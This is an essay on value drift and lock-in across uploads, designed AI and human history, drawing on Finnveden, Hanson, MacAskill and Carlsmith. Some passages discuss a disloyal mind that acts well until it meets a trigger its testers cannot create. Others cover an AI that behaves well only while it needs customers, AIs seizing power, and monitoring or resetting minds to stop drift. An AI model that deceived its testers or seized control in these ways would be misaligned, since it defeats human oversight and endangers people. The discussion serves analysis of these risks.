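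A correctly running mind can still change its values by learning, so the institution would give ultimate authority to minds that have learned little since they were saved. Suppose in year ninety the sea floods a nearby town, and the council asks Harriet's trust to cut down part of the wood and build houses for sixty families. The trustees restart Harriet as she was in the week she signed the deed, tell her what she needs to know, and ask her to decide. Her values have had no time to change, but her answer may depend on how the trustees describe the flood. They could therefore start several copies of her, brief them differently, and let them discuss the decision and what to tell the next copy.

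The manager could serve Harriet without understanding her wishes perfectly, as long as he wants to do whatever the restarted Harriets decide and asks when he isn't sure. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively prefer this arrangement for complicated goals, partly because it should be easier to check that a manager wants to obey one source than that he has absorbed all of Harriet's values. Less experienced copies could supervise those who had been in the job for years. A copy with a week's experience may not be able to judge every lease, but it can stop a sale of the whole wood.

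Bostrom had suggested something similar for individuals in 2004. Before modifying her own mind, an upload could make a copy of herself and give it the power to undo the change within a certain time. If Ines added the part that finds patients who could leave hospital soonest, her copy could remove it when she saw what was happening on the ward. The copy might also undo a change that Ines would have come to approve of, since the copy wouldn't have had the same experiences.

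No amount of testing can cover every situation. A disloyal mind might behave well until it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the two prime factors of an enormous number. The mind could check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers may be unable to find them and so can't test how it would respond. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a mind closely whenever it meets something this new, and reading its intentions from its internal workings. Reading intentions might not be possible with early uploads, because their makers would have copied the brain without understanding how it represents them.

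### What a majority vote can correct

If values sometimes change at random, several minds can vote on each decision. Suppose each of three minds has a 1 per cent chance of judging wrongly, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or if all three are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 per cent. With five minds, at least three have to be wrong, and the chance falls to about 0.001 per cent.

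The vote cannot correct a mistake that all the minds share. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance in each case that something misleads all of them, adding voters soon stops helping.

| Minds voting | Expected wrong decisions in 10,000, independent errors only | With a further 0.1% chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

Five copies of Harriet from the same saved state are poor voters because they share her mistaken beliefs. If she had misunderstood how oaks spread disease, all five would have misunderstood it too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the voters slightly different backgrounds, which would make their mistakes more independent. But the more their experiences differ, the more their values may differ, and the less certain the trustees can be that the majority judges as Harriet would.

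Voting also works better for approving plans than for making them. Five minds asked how to protect a wood might give five different answers, so one could propose a plan and the others could vote on whether it was safe, much as some armies require two people to launch a nuclear weapon.

If the judges kept disagreeing, a cautious institution could choose an option that none of them thought disastrous. If some argument regularly changed the judges' values, the institution could prevent anyone from hearing it. It could even end philosophical research, so that nobody discovered a contradiction in its principles. The most extreme measure would be to stop all technological and social change, after which no unfamiliar questions would arise.

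### What is feasible and what is likely

Lock-in is a state in which the values that govern a civilisation stay fixed for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues define it by what an extremely well-informed observer could predict. Global values become locked in at a certain time if many different values might have prevailed among the powerful before it, but only a much smaller range might afterwards, and the powerful are very unlikely to adopt values outside that range, even though they may still be able to.

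Their main claim is that advanced AI would make such a state feasible. They are confident that an institution could preserve a detailed record of its values and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less certain that its agents would stay faithful to those values. They know of no convincing objection, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that such a state could last for millions of years on Earth, if the institution were willing to stagnate completely. They also think it more likely than not that it could last a trillion years if no alien civilisation interferes.

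Finnveden and colleagues discuss only briefly whether anyone would do this. Perhaps almost nobody would create an institution whose goals they could never revise. People who reflected for long enough might also end up with similar values, which would make the early choices matter less. Finnveden and colleagues think getting rival powers to agree would be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

However, Finnveden and colleagues point out that rulers have wanted permanence before. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one and gave his monuments names that described them as lasting forever. After his death the old religion gradually returned, and people demolished many of the monuments. Loyal successors might have prevented this. Finnveden and colleagues also argue that the longer a civilisation lasts, the more likely it is to enter a stable state that it never leaves.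 If the chance of entering such a state were 0.1 per cent each year, it would be about 63 per cent over 1,000 years and over 99 per cent over 5,000. The conclusion depends on whether truly permanent states are possible, and they are less sure of that.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects that last for a large part of civilisation's future. He expects uncertainty about the future's value, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes such as AI-enforced institutions, very long lives, and the power to design new people's preferences, rather than to extinction or AI takeover.

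A government could secure its power for a very long time without planning a million years ahead. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes how a short period of secure power can lead to a longer one, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are safe for ten years could use the time to make themselves safe for another twenty, then another forty. After ten such periods they would have ruled for 10,230 years, but they would have to succeed every time. If each period carries a 10 per cent risk of failure, the chance of surviving all ten is only about 35 per cent, and it keeps falling with each further period. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with each period, the chance of never failing is about 81 per cent. To have a good chance of ruling indefinitely, the leaders would therefore have to make each renewal safer than the last.

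MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. But identical copies can have conflicting goals, because each may want things for himself. Every member of this Politburo would want to be the one who ruled, and each would know exactly how ruthless the others were. A dictator could expect more loyalty from copies of a devoted subordinate than from copies of himself.

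Long life might also matter less than the example suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, so most evidently lose power for other reasons. They also report Caplan's view that the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both can be true, because a party can outlast a dictator and change direction when he dies. Still, together they suggest that reliable soldiers and officials would do more to preserve a regime than an immortal leader.

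Values might stabilize without anyone trying to hold them fixed. A reader of MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, argued that technological, economic and demographic changes cause much of the change in values, and that all three will slow greatly after a period of very rapid growth. This is plausible for changes caused by new machines and ways of living, but it doesn't cover changes inside a mind, such as an upload gradually losing concern for its patients after centuries on the same ward.

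### Whether only a singleton could stop harmful selection

Even a country that fixed its own values perfectly could be outcompeted by a neighbour with different ones. This was Bostrom's main reason for taking seriously the idea of a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. If competition favours minds that have given up everything enjoyable, he saw only two ways to save the minds that have not.

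People could try to stop more competitive minds from appearing. Uploads could check each copy against the original before running it, but ordinary growth and learning might still produce such a mind. To prevent that, a society would have to forbid experiments and reorganisation, and Bostrom thought such a "fossilized" world would be undesirable in itself. The ban would also come too late, because some people alive today already have the preferences that competition would reward.

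The alternative is to change what competition rewards, as his tax on outsourcing would. But if only one country adopted the tax, it would still have to compete with other countries, and selection would resume at that level. The country might even drop the tax before it lost anything, because it expected to lose. A singleton has no rivals, so it could keep the tax permanently.

The argument applies only if competition would favour joyless minds, which it wouldn't if decoupling held. The argument's "only" may also be too strong. MacAskill notes that if star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, whoever holds them at the start might keep them indefinitely, so a slow-growing people could survive beside faster-growing ones. But they would need to reach star systems in time, and if these belong to whoever arrives first, the faster-growing peoples will take most of them.

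In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as any order that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes and the division of land. It could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship or a very capable machine that did little except keep the peace. It could also be a moral code under which followers favoured one another, if enough people followed it to make joining worthwhile for everyone else. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

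He also gave the main objection, that with a singleton "All the eggs are in one basket." When one country today adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate or see that their neighbours live better, and other countries may overtake it or intervene. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton. A good one might preserve different societies within its borders to reduce the danger.

### Fixing mistakes as well as values

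A method that stops a mind's values from drifting also stops its moral mistakes from being corrected. MacAskill says that restarting an original AI to check on its successors would be like calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. If Americans in 1860 could have asked Madison about slavery, they would have been consulting a man who owned slaves until he died. Taking a vote among a hundred copies of Madison would not have helped, because they would all have shared his moral mistakes.

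MacAskill worries about a similar loss when people can design their successors. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on each generation forming some of its own views. Parents and governments who could choose the next generation's preferences might remove that source of progress without meaning any harm. A dictator with the same power could make his subjects sincerely approve of him, so he wouldn't need secret police.

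Some writers treat lock-in as bad almost by definition. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, uses the word for a situation in which some feature of the world, "typically a negative element of human culture", stays stable for centuries or longer. But people who want human rights or democracy to last also want some kind of stability. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society may need to make some things permanent to stop anyone from making bad values permanent.

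They suggest an institution that would resist all change except from sources that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. A constitution might forbid torture forever and leave everything else to elections. Similarly, Harriet could forbid the trustees to sell the wood for profit but let them decide how to respond to fungus or floods.

This seems much better than fixing a complete set of values, but whatever is allowed to change the values would need protection too. If a party could make a million loyal copies, or raise a generation that was bound to agree with it, it could win every election without breaking a rule. Somebody would have to decide at the start who could vote and how much influence over voters was acceptable. Those decisions would be among the hardest to correct later, because the people they shut out would have no vote to change them with.

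### What resetting would do to the minds

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequent resets, and some of their tests, would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds. They add that AIs may have moral claims too, though engineers might be able to design AIs that this treatment wouldn't harm. An upload would not have that protection, because it would have a human mind.

A police force with a million posts that replaced every officer daily would delete 365 million copies a year. This may be acceptable if deletion is only the loss of a day's memory, as Parfit's view suggests. But if deletion is death, the force would kill more people in a year than any government in history has killed.

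The officer's consent helps less than it might seem to, because she gave it before the engineers saved her, so every copy begins by agreeing. If a copy later decides that it wants to live, or that its orders are wrong, a replacement that has never had the thought will be doing the job by the next morning. A thousand copies in a row could reach the same conclusion, and none would know about the others unless somebody kept a record and read it. The government would see a force that never complained, and might take that as proof that the officers were content. An honest government could keep the record and stop when the objections mounted, but then the officers' experience would be changing its policy, which is what the resets were meant to prevent.

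A judge like Harriet would be reset far less often, though she might suffer more each time. Whenever the trustees restart her, she remembers signing the deed a few days earlier, and somebody has to tell her that her friends have been dead for decades. She grieves and decides about the wood, and then that run of her mind ends. The trustees could spare her some grief by telling her less, but she could hardly judge what the estate needed in year ninety if she believed it was still year one.

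## Whether machines make value drift worse than it already is

Harriet feared that her manager's values would change over a century, but her trustees' values would probably change too, as would those of everyone they knew. Hanson argued in a blog post on value drift that values change with or without machines. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, discussed the central passage with his readers.

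Hanson argued that human values have changed enormously, mostly because circumstances changed and some groups outcompeted others, and only a little because of argument. In his view, they would keep changing even if nobody ever built a thinking machine. Uploads would inherit people's capacity to take on new values, and might gain more of it through direct changes to their brains. Designed AI could in principle hold any values, but in the shorter run it would fill jobs that people do now, or similar ones. Machines would therefore speed up value drift, but Hanson saw no reason for people who worry about drift to focus on AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said he didn't think AI would destroy much more of the future's value than other scenarios would.

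### How far human values have moved

Most people today think democracy and gender equality are good, and violence and wealth inequality are bad. According to *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (Morris 2015), most people in the ten thousand years before the nineteenth century thought the opposite.

Suppose Thomas is a farmer in Norfolk in 1700. He believes that wives should obey their husbands, that God gave the squire authority over him, that public hangings are good entertainment, and that nobody in the parish should starve. His descendant Beth, who runs a pharmacy in Norwich today, shares only the last of these beliefs.

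In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation with Hanson in which the AI researcher Katja Grace doubted that values had changed as much as such examples suggest. She distinguished instrumental values, which people hold because of what they lead to, from core values, such as valuing happiness, which have changed much less. Thomas may have revered the squire partly because the squire could evict him. Beth has no squire, but she too wants a secure home and her neighbours' good opinion.

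Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also doubted that anyone can tell which of their own goals are the core ones. A merchant may not know whether he wants profits so that people will like him or wants people to like him so that he can make profits. Hanson then described increasingly abstract levels of values. Someone might accept the loss of a favourite song if hip hop survives, or the loss of hip hop if music survives, or even the loss of music if people still enjoy something difficult that allows for skill and expression. He knew of no principle for deciding at which level to stop.

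It's hard to say how much values have changed, because the answer depends on how abstractly we describe them. Nearly all of Thomas's values have gone if we describe them in detail, but if we describe them abstractly enough, nothing could count as a loss. Grace reasonably answered that she could recognise some losses without being able to define what she valued. She was sure that a world where nothing happened except a number growing in a ledger would lack what she cared about.

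History partly supports her view. Foragers, farmers and factory workers lived very differently, so whatever they all cared about has survived great changes in circumstances. Affection for one's children is a likely example. But all these people had human brains, so their history doesn't show whether the same values would last in a different kind of mind.

### What changed them, and whether earlier people would approve

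Hanson thinks argument has been a weak cause of changes in values, and that people instead go along with changes in the world. Garfinkel agrees that values have not driven most long-run change. He thinks, for example, that farmers' greater acceptance of hierarchy and slavery resulted largely from new technology and a new economy. His rough guess is that, without technological and economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did.

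One of Garfinkel's readers pointed out, as a counterexample, that vegetarianism has for centuries been much more common in India than in China, even southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Garfinkel accepted that such differences can be important and last a long time, but still thought technology explains more over longer periods.

Attempts to measure how values pass from one generation to the next have had mixed success. The forum thread *Can we influence the values of our descendants* discusses several studies that found no strong effect of past values on present ones. One participant objected that the studies measured only narrow features of the past and present. The writer granted that some things clearly pass down, such as annual Christmas gatherings, and suggested that religion and political leanings might pass down better than personal traits such as trust.

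People might have approved of changes in their values even if argument did little to cause those changes. Beth may disapprove of hangings only because she grew up in a safe and prosperous city, but Thomas might agree with her if he had time to see how her city manages without them. His agreement would make this an endorsed change, even though nobody argued Beth into it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar claim in his conversation with Hanson. In Lantz's account, he thought an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would be shocked by our world at first but would come to see much good in it. He thought most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse most of our values, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson answered that they might not forgive us for abandoning their gods, neglecting our family lines, talking back to our elders, and putting romance before duty to our families.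 Mowshowitz thought many of the old attitudes had served a purpose. For example, if people worshipped Apollo partly to get something in return, they might stop once they learned it didn't work. Hanson replied that most people do not think of their attitudes to marriage, war or death as means to an end.

Joe Carlsmith discusses the same question in an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. If someone could have explained to him why this was wrong, and he had come to agree, then preventing later people from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be by our values if they reflected on them.

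Nobody can check whether Aristotle would approve of modern values, because no copy of his mind exists. The people who predict his answer grew up with those values, so they have a motive to think he would approve. Mowshowitz and Carlsmith are probably right about some changes, such as the end of slavery, but the case seems much weaker for religion. Thomas might admire Beth's medicines and still think she had given up the only thing that mattered.

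### Whether human nature limits the drift

Hanson sees no obvious limit to the values that people could come to hold, because cultures already vary so widely. But some of his work suggests that human nature pulls values in certain directions. In the blog post *Staying Like Foragers*, he argues that selection between cultures has weakened, and that rich, healthy and peaceful societies have drifted back towards the attitudes of foragers, which our DNA makes more natural to us than those of farmers. According to Lantz, Hanson adds that modern people are still like farmers at work, where they obey orders, but like foragers at home, where they enjoy travel, art and sexual freedom.

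If this is right, thousands of years of farming did not erase the older preferences, and people went back to them when they could afford to. Human values may therefore change a great deal while staying within a limited range. Garfinkel thinks that biology gives people at least very strong biases towards certain values, and that AI need not share those biases.

The limit might not last even without machines, because genetic engineering could alter the biases. An accurate upload would start with the same biases as its original, though engineers might later edit those biases. Designed AI would have similar biases only if its makers managed to build them in.

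### Whether AI in human jobs would have human values

Hanson gives a commercial reason to expect that they would. An AI sells better if it acts as if it shares its customers' values. He compares this to raising children, whom adults pressure to act as if they share adult values until eventually they do. In a 2017 essay, reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, he also expected AI's work to stay divided into recognisable jobs, firms and professions. Software tends to be structured like the organisations that write it, and he thought those organisations would keep their familiar forms.

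Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that people will train AIs to fit into the economy to the claim that the AIs will have values like ours. Suppose a company trains an AI to run Beth's pharmacy, and the AI learns to be patient with customers and honest about doses because the company rewards this. The training lets us predict a lot about how the AI will behave at the counter, but much less about what it would do if it controlled every pharmacy in the country and no longer needed customers. Unlike AIs, children are born with brains that evolved to learn from other people. The same pressure on an AI might produce only good behaviour at work.

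Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this worry much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases them as claiming that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. His title suggests his objection, which is that people are also products of evolution and future people will live in circumstances evolution never prepared them for, so the claim seems to count against nearly any changed future. This is a fair objection to the strongest version of the claim, but we have seen what people want in thousands of different societies, and we have no comparable evidence about designed AI.

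The comparison also holds only while AIs work among people. Once most of their customers and colleagues are other machines, AIs may no longer need human manners to succeed.

### What speed alone would do

Hanson estimates that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years and that an economy run by AI might double every month. His first guess is that all kinds of social change would speed up together. Change would then be 180 times as fast, and a century's worth would take less than seven months. If Beth lived another fifty years, she would see as much change as 9,000 years would bring at the present pace.

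How much this matters depends on whether anything pulls values back. Suppose, as a simple model, that a society's values take one step in a random direction every time its economy doubles. With nothing to pull them back, their typical distance from the starting point is the square root of the number of steps. Now suppose that human nature pulls them a tenth of the way back to the starting point before each new step.

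| | Steps in a century | Typical distance with no pull | Typical distance with the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy doubles every 15 years | about 7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Economy doubles every month | 1,200 | 35 | 2.3 |

With the pull, the faster society ends the century barely further from its starting point than the slower one. Without it, the faster society drifts about thirteen times as far. Hanson's view that machines mainly add speed is therefore much more reassuring for uploads, which would inherit the pull, than for designed AI, which might not. The size of the pull is invented, and real changes may not be random. If every step went in the same direction and nothing pulled values back, the faster society would move 180 times as far.

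Hanson conceded that faster change makes drift worse for people with "intermediate discount rates". A discount rate measures how much less someone cares about each later year. Suppose Beth cares 1 per cent less about each year than about the one before, and society's values become worthless to her after the economy has doubled twenty times. At the present pace this takes 300 years, and about 95 per cent of what she cares about happens within that time. If the economy doubles every month, it takes twenty months, and less than 2 per cent of what she cares about happens within that time. The speed makes little difference to someone who cares only about next week, who loses almost nothing either way, or to someone who cares equally about every future age, who loses nearly everything either way.

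He added that people who care about others should discount the future by how much the world has changed, not by how many years have passed. Beth might reasonably disagree, because if her daughter is alive in ten years, she will still be Beth's daughter, however many times the economy has doubled.

Speed would also make mistakes harder to correct. A parliament elected every four years would go through 48 doublings between elections, equivalent to 720 years at the present pace. Hanson recognised that when the world speeds up, those who don't speed up with it face greater risks unless they have fast allies. He thought people could gain such allies by creating uploads or becoming uploads themselves. This may be the best reason to want uploads even in a world that already has designed AI.

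### Drift compared with violent replacement

Thomas's values gave way to Beth's over some ten generations. His children inherited the farm, and nobody had to kill him or steal his land. Carlsmith thinks Hanson misses much of what people fear about AI by treating an AI takeover as another such change.

In his reconstruction, people fear future AIs more than future humans for two reasons. AIs might murder people, overthrow governments and seize property, and their values might make the future nearly worthless. Hanson rejects both. He expects AIs to be roughly like humans and, as with uploads, relies on ordinary law and social incentives to restrain them. Carlsmith replies that Hanson is too quick to assume the law will still protect people once AIs hold most of the hard power.

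One reader of the essay defended Hanson by arguing that clever people don't band together against everyone else, and that AIs might be just as divided. This is much like Hanson's own comparison about short and tall people. Another reader answered that unless many of the AIs are reliably on our side, the result for us could be much the same as if they were united against us. There is historical precedent for this in North America, where European powers fought one another for centuries and the people who already lived there still lost most of their land.

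This objection holds even if AI values would drift no further than human ones. If machines that shared all of Beth's tastes killed her and took the pharmacy, they would have done her a terrible wrong, although the world might still have music and kindness in it.

Carlsmith also questions why human drift should make anyone calmer about AI. If our descendants would otherwise end up with values we'd find worthless even on reflection, that seems a reason to influence them more. In Lantz's account, Hanson thought this would be neither feasible nor fair. He argued that we let our children choose part of what they become, and that it would have been a mistake for engineers in 1960 to decide what all later computers could be like. Hanson also asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. Carlsmith points out that almost anyone would be glad that earlier people hadn't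 fixed their values, whatever those values were. If we somehow created people who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks would be glad.

He shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling later generations, but notes that influencing which people come to exist is different from brainwashing someone who already exists. If a boulder is about to hit a button that will create Sally, and you divert it to a button that will create Bill, you haven't tampered with Sally's mind.

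In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett objects more to favouritism than to control. He expects AIs to think much like us in many respects. He would give AIs a place in the legal system and some control of the future even if they don't share our goals, as we do with children who don't share our exact values. He considers preferring human values to AI values "largely arbitrary" from an impartial point of view. His case depends partly on whether AIs will resemble us and partly on whether it is wrong to favour one's own kind, which no discovery about AI could settle.

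### Hanson's later worry about human culture

Hanson has since become more worried about what will happen to human values without machines. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he describes "cultural drift", meaning cultural changes that are neither the result of selection nor a response that earlier selection built into us. A few centuries ago, hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures lived close to starvation. If Thomas's parish had decided that ploughing was sinful, its people would have gone hungry, and neighbours who still ploughed would have taken over the land.

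Today a few very large cultures have replaced the small ones. They are rich and rarely at war, so a culture may survive for generations after making a harmful change. Yet people are quickly changing their deepest values about work, family and death. Hanson doesn't claim to know which changes are harmful, but he guesses that a thousand unchecked changes are bad overall. He compares this with business, where he says most innovation comes from better firms replacing worse ones. Firms' leaders have strong incentives to stop their culture from decaying, and more power over it than any government has over a nation's culture, but they usually fail.

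Hanson uses "bad" mainly to mean maladaptive, or less able to survive and spread. A culture could be maladaptive and still be kind and happy. His evidence for the decline is indirect because there are too few large cultures to compare, and he admits firms are an imperfect guide to them.

The later worry seems to conflict with the earlier argument, in which competition was one of the main things that changed values. The two are compatible if competition caused most of the change until modern times and has since weakened. The worry gives Hanson another reason not to single out AI, because a future without machines looks worse than people usually assume. According to the show notes of The Trajectory, he warns that the present world order is likely to collapse unless it changes course radically, and that a more adaptive successor would then replace it.

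He has become a little more hopeful that human-level AI or uploads could solve the problem if they arrive before civilisation declines. They might do so by restoring the many small cultures and strong competition of the peasant parishes. But competition among machine cultures would favour whatever helped those cultures spread. An AI-run pharmacy chain might grow faster if it stopped serving villages, just as Ruth's lineage grew by asking for little. Uploads or AIs might therefore keep a civilisation going without keeping the values that made people want to save it.

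### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose influence without anyone attacking them or any mind changing its values. Governments and firms serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions depend on human workers, who can resist orders. Suppose a minister orders his department to illegally cut off widows' pensions. Some clerks delay, one tells a newspaper, and several resign. If designed AIs that faithfully obey the minister have replaced the clerks, the payments stop that night. The widows lose the unwritten protection the clerks gave them, even though the AIs worked as intended.

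The computer scientist David Duvenaud and others call this process gradual disempowerment. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud says he expects people to consider it irresponsible to let humans make important decisions once machines are better at them. In a summary of the interview, Wiblin describes three ways people might lose influence. In the economy, they would stop being essential producers and become "meddlesome parasites". In politics, states would no longer need them. Duvenaud regards liberal democracy as a historical exception that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. In culture, ideas could spread from machine to machine even if they did people no good. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, a personal judgment that nobody can check against a record of similar cases.

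Some economists doubt that people will lose their jobs so soon, because machines might have to be well above human level before nobody could find work. The interviewer accepts this but thinks it only delays the problem. Eventually, machines may do everything people can for less than it costs to feed a person.

Hanson's essays suggest a different reply, which is that economic growth could make up for larger losses to AIs. Owners and citizens already lose something to managers and officials who serve themselves, and in 2023 he argued that people could tolerate losing two or four times as much to AIs. If the loss rose from 10 per cent of output to 40 per cent, people would get 60 out of every 100 instead of 90. If output then doubled in a month, they would get 120. This growth would help people buy goods that the economy can produce more of, but it helps less with Norfolk farmland, because what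 people can afford there depends on how rich they are compared with everyone else. The argument also depends on the loss stopping at 40 per cent, and people who no longer work, fight or govern may have no way to stop it there.

Garfinkel questions how much control people have to lose in the first place. Nobody chose for farming to replace foraging, for states to form, or for diseases to spread. He thinks no generation really gets to choose the future while competition is strong or values drift substantially at random. He suggests three clearer versions of the worry: even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare opportunity to coordinate and decide what comes next.

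His clearest example is the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. These people may have almost as much control over the distant future as foragers did twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives. Gradual disempowerment could cause the same loss of control over daily life. It wouldn't help the widows that Thomas had no say over the year 2026 either.

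Garfinkel adds that all three outcomes are possible even if AIs do roughly what their users want. People might, for political reasons, miss the opportunity to coordinate, as happened with the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons. One of his readers thought the opportunity might also be our last, because AI would take control of the future one way or another. That would require something like lock-in, which Finnveden and colleagues think advanced AI would make feasible.

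### Three senses in which human values could last

Some of these disagreements persist because people mean different things when they ask whether human values will shape the future. They may be asking whether later values will come from ours through a series of minds that copied, taught or trained one another (descent). They may be asking whether later agents will want much the same things as we do, however they came to want them (resemblance). Or they may be asking whether we would approve of the later values on reflection, even where they differ from ours (endorsement).

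Beth's belief that nobody should starve came down to her from people like Thomas. It resembles his belief, and he would approve of it. Her view of marriage also traces back to his parish, but it doesn't resemble his view, and he might never accept it. A fisherman in Japan in 1700 might have agreed with Thomas about feeding the hungry even though their villages had no contact, so their beliefs would resemble each other without recent shared descent.

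| Future | Descent | Resemblance | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans only | Strong, through upbringing and custom | Likely in basic tastes, doubtful in morals and religion | Uncertain, as it is for Thomas |
| Mostly uploads | Strongest, because copies start with whole human minds | Close at first, then dependent on selection and editing | Low if only work survives, perhaps high if uploads stay free and varied |
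| Mostly designed AI | Weaker, through training and design | Anything from close to none | Anything from very high to none |

A future of uploads does best by descent, but that guarantees little about what the uploads would value. Bostrom's joyless workers could have minds descended from human brains and still have lost everything that people enjoyed. Designed AI has the widest range of possible outcomes. A society of AIs that understood what people would want after careful thought, and acted on it, could do better by endorsement than our own grandchildren would. AIs that cared only about a number in a ledger would fail by both resemblance and endorsement, even though humans had built them.

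A future without machines would not be better in every respect. People would probably keep friendship and music, because they would still have human bodies and brains, at least until they began to alter them. But Hanson may be right that their moral beliefs would eventually seem as strange to Beth as hers would to Thomas. She might also prefer a society of uploads that kept her belief in equality to a human society that had brought back public hangings.

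Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could find out whether training gives AIs values that persist outside their jobs, and whether human values stay within a range. Historians and economists could study what has protected people who had little power. If earlier versions of minds were saved, someone might even ask them whether they endorse later values.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. According to Lantz, Mowshowitz would be mostly content with a galaxy that had the values of China in 2000 BC, because he broadly accepts something he sees in how biological humans have adapted to different conditions. Hanson would rather have descendants with very different values spread across the galaxies than keep human values safe by never leaving the solar system. Beth could accept both men's forecasts and still not want either future.

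Grace and Hanson disagree in a similar way about conscious experience. Hanson expects AIs to inherit our quarrels, such as the one between Plato's followers and Aristotle's, and to care about them sincerely. Grace thinks that much of the value would be missing if the AIs felt nothing. Hanson answers that there will never be physical proof of consciousness either way. If he is right, people will have to decide whether such machines are worthy heirs without knowing whether they feel anything.
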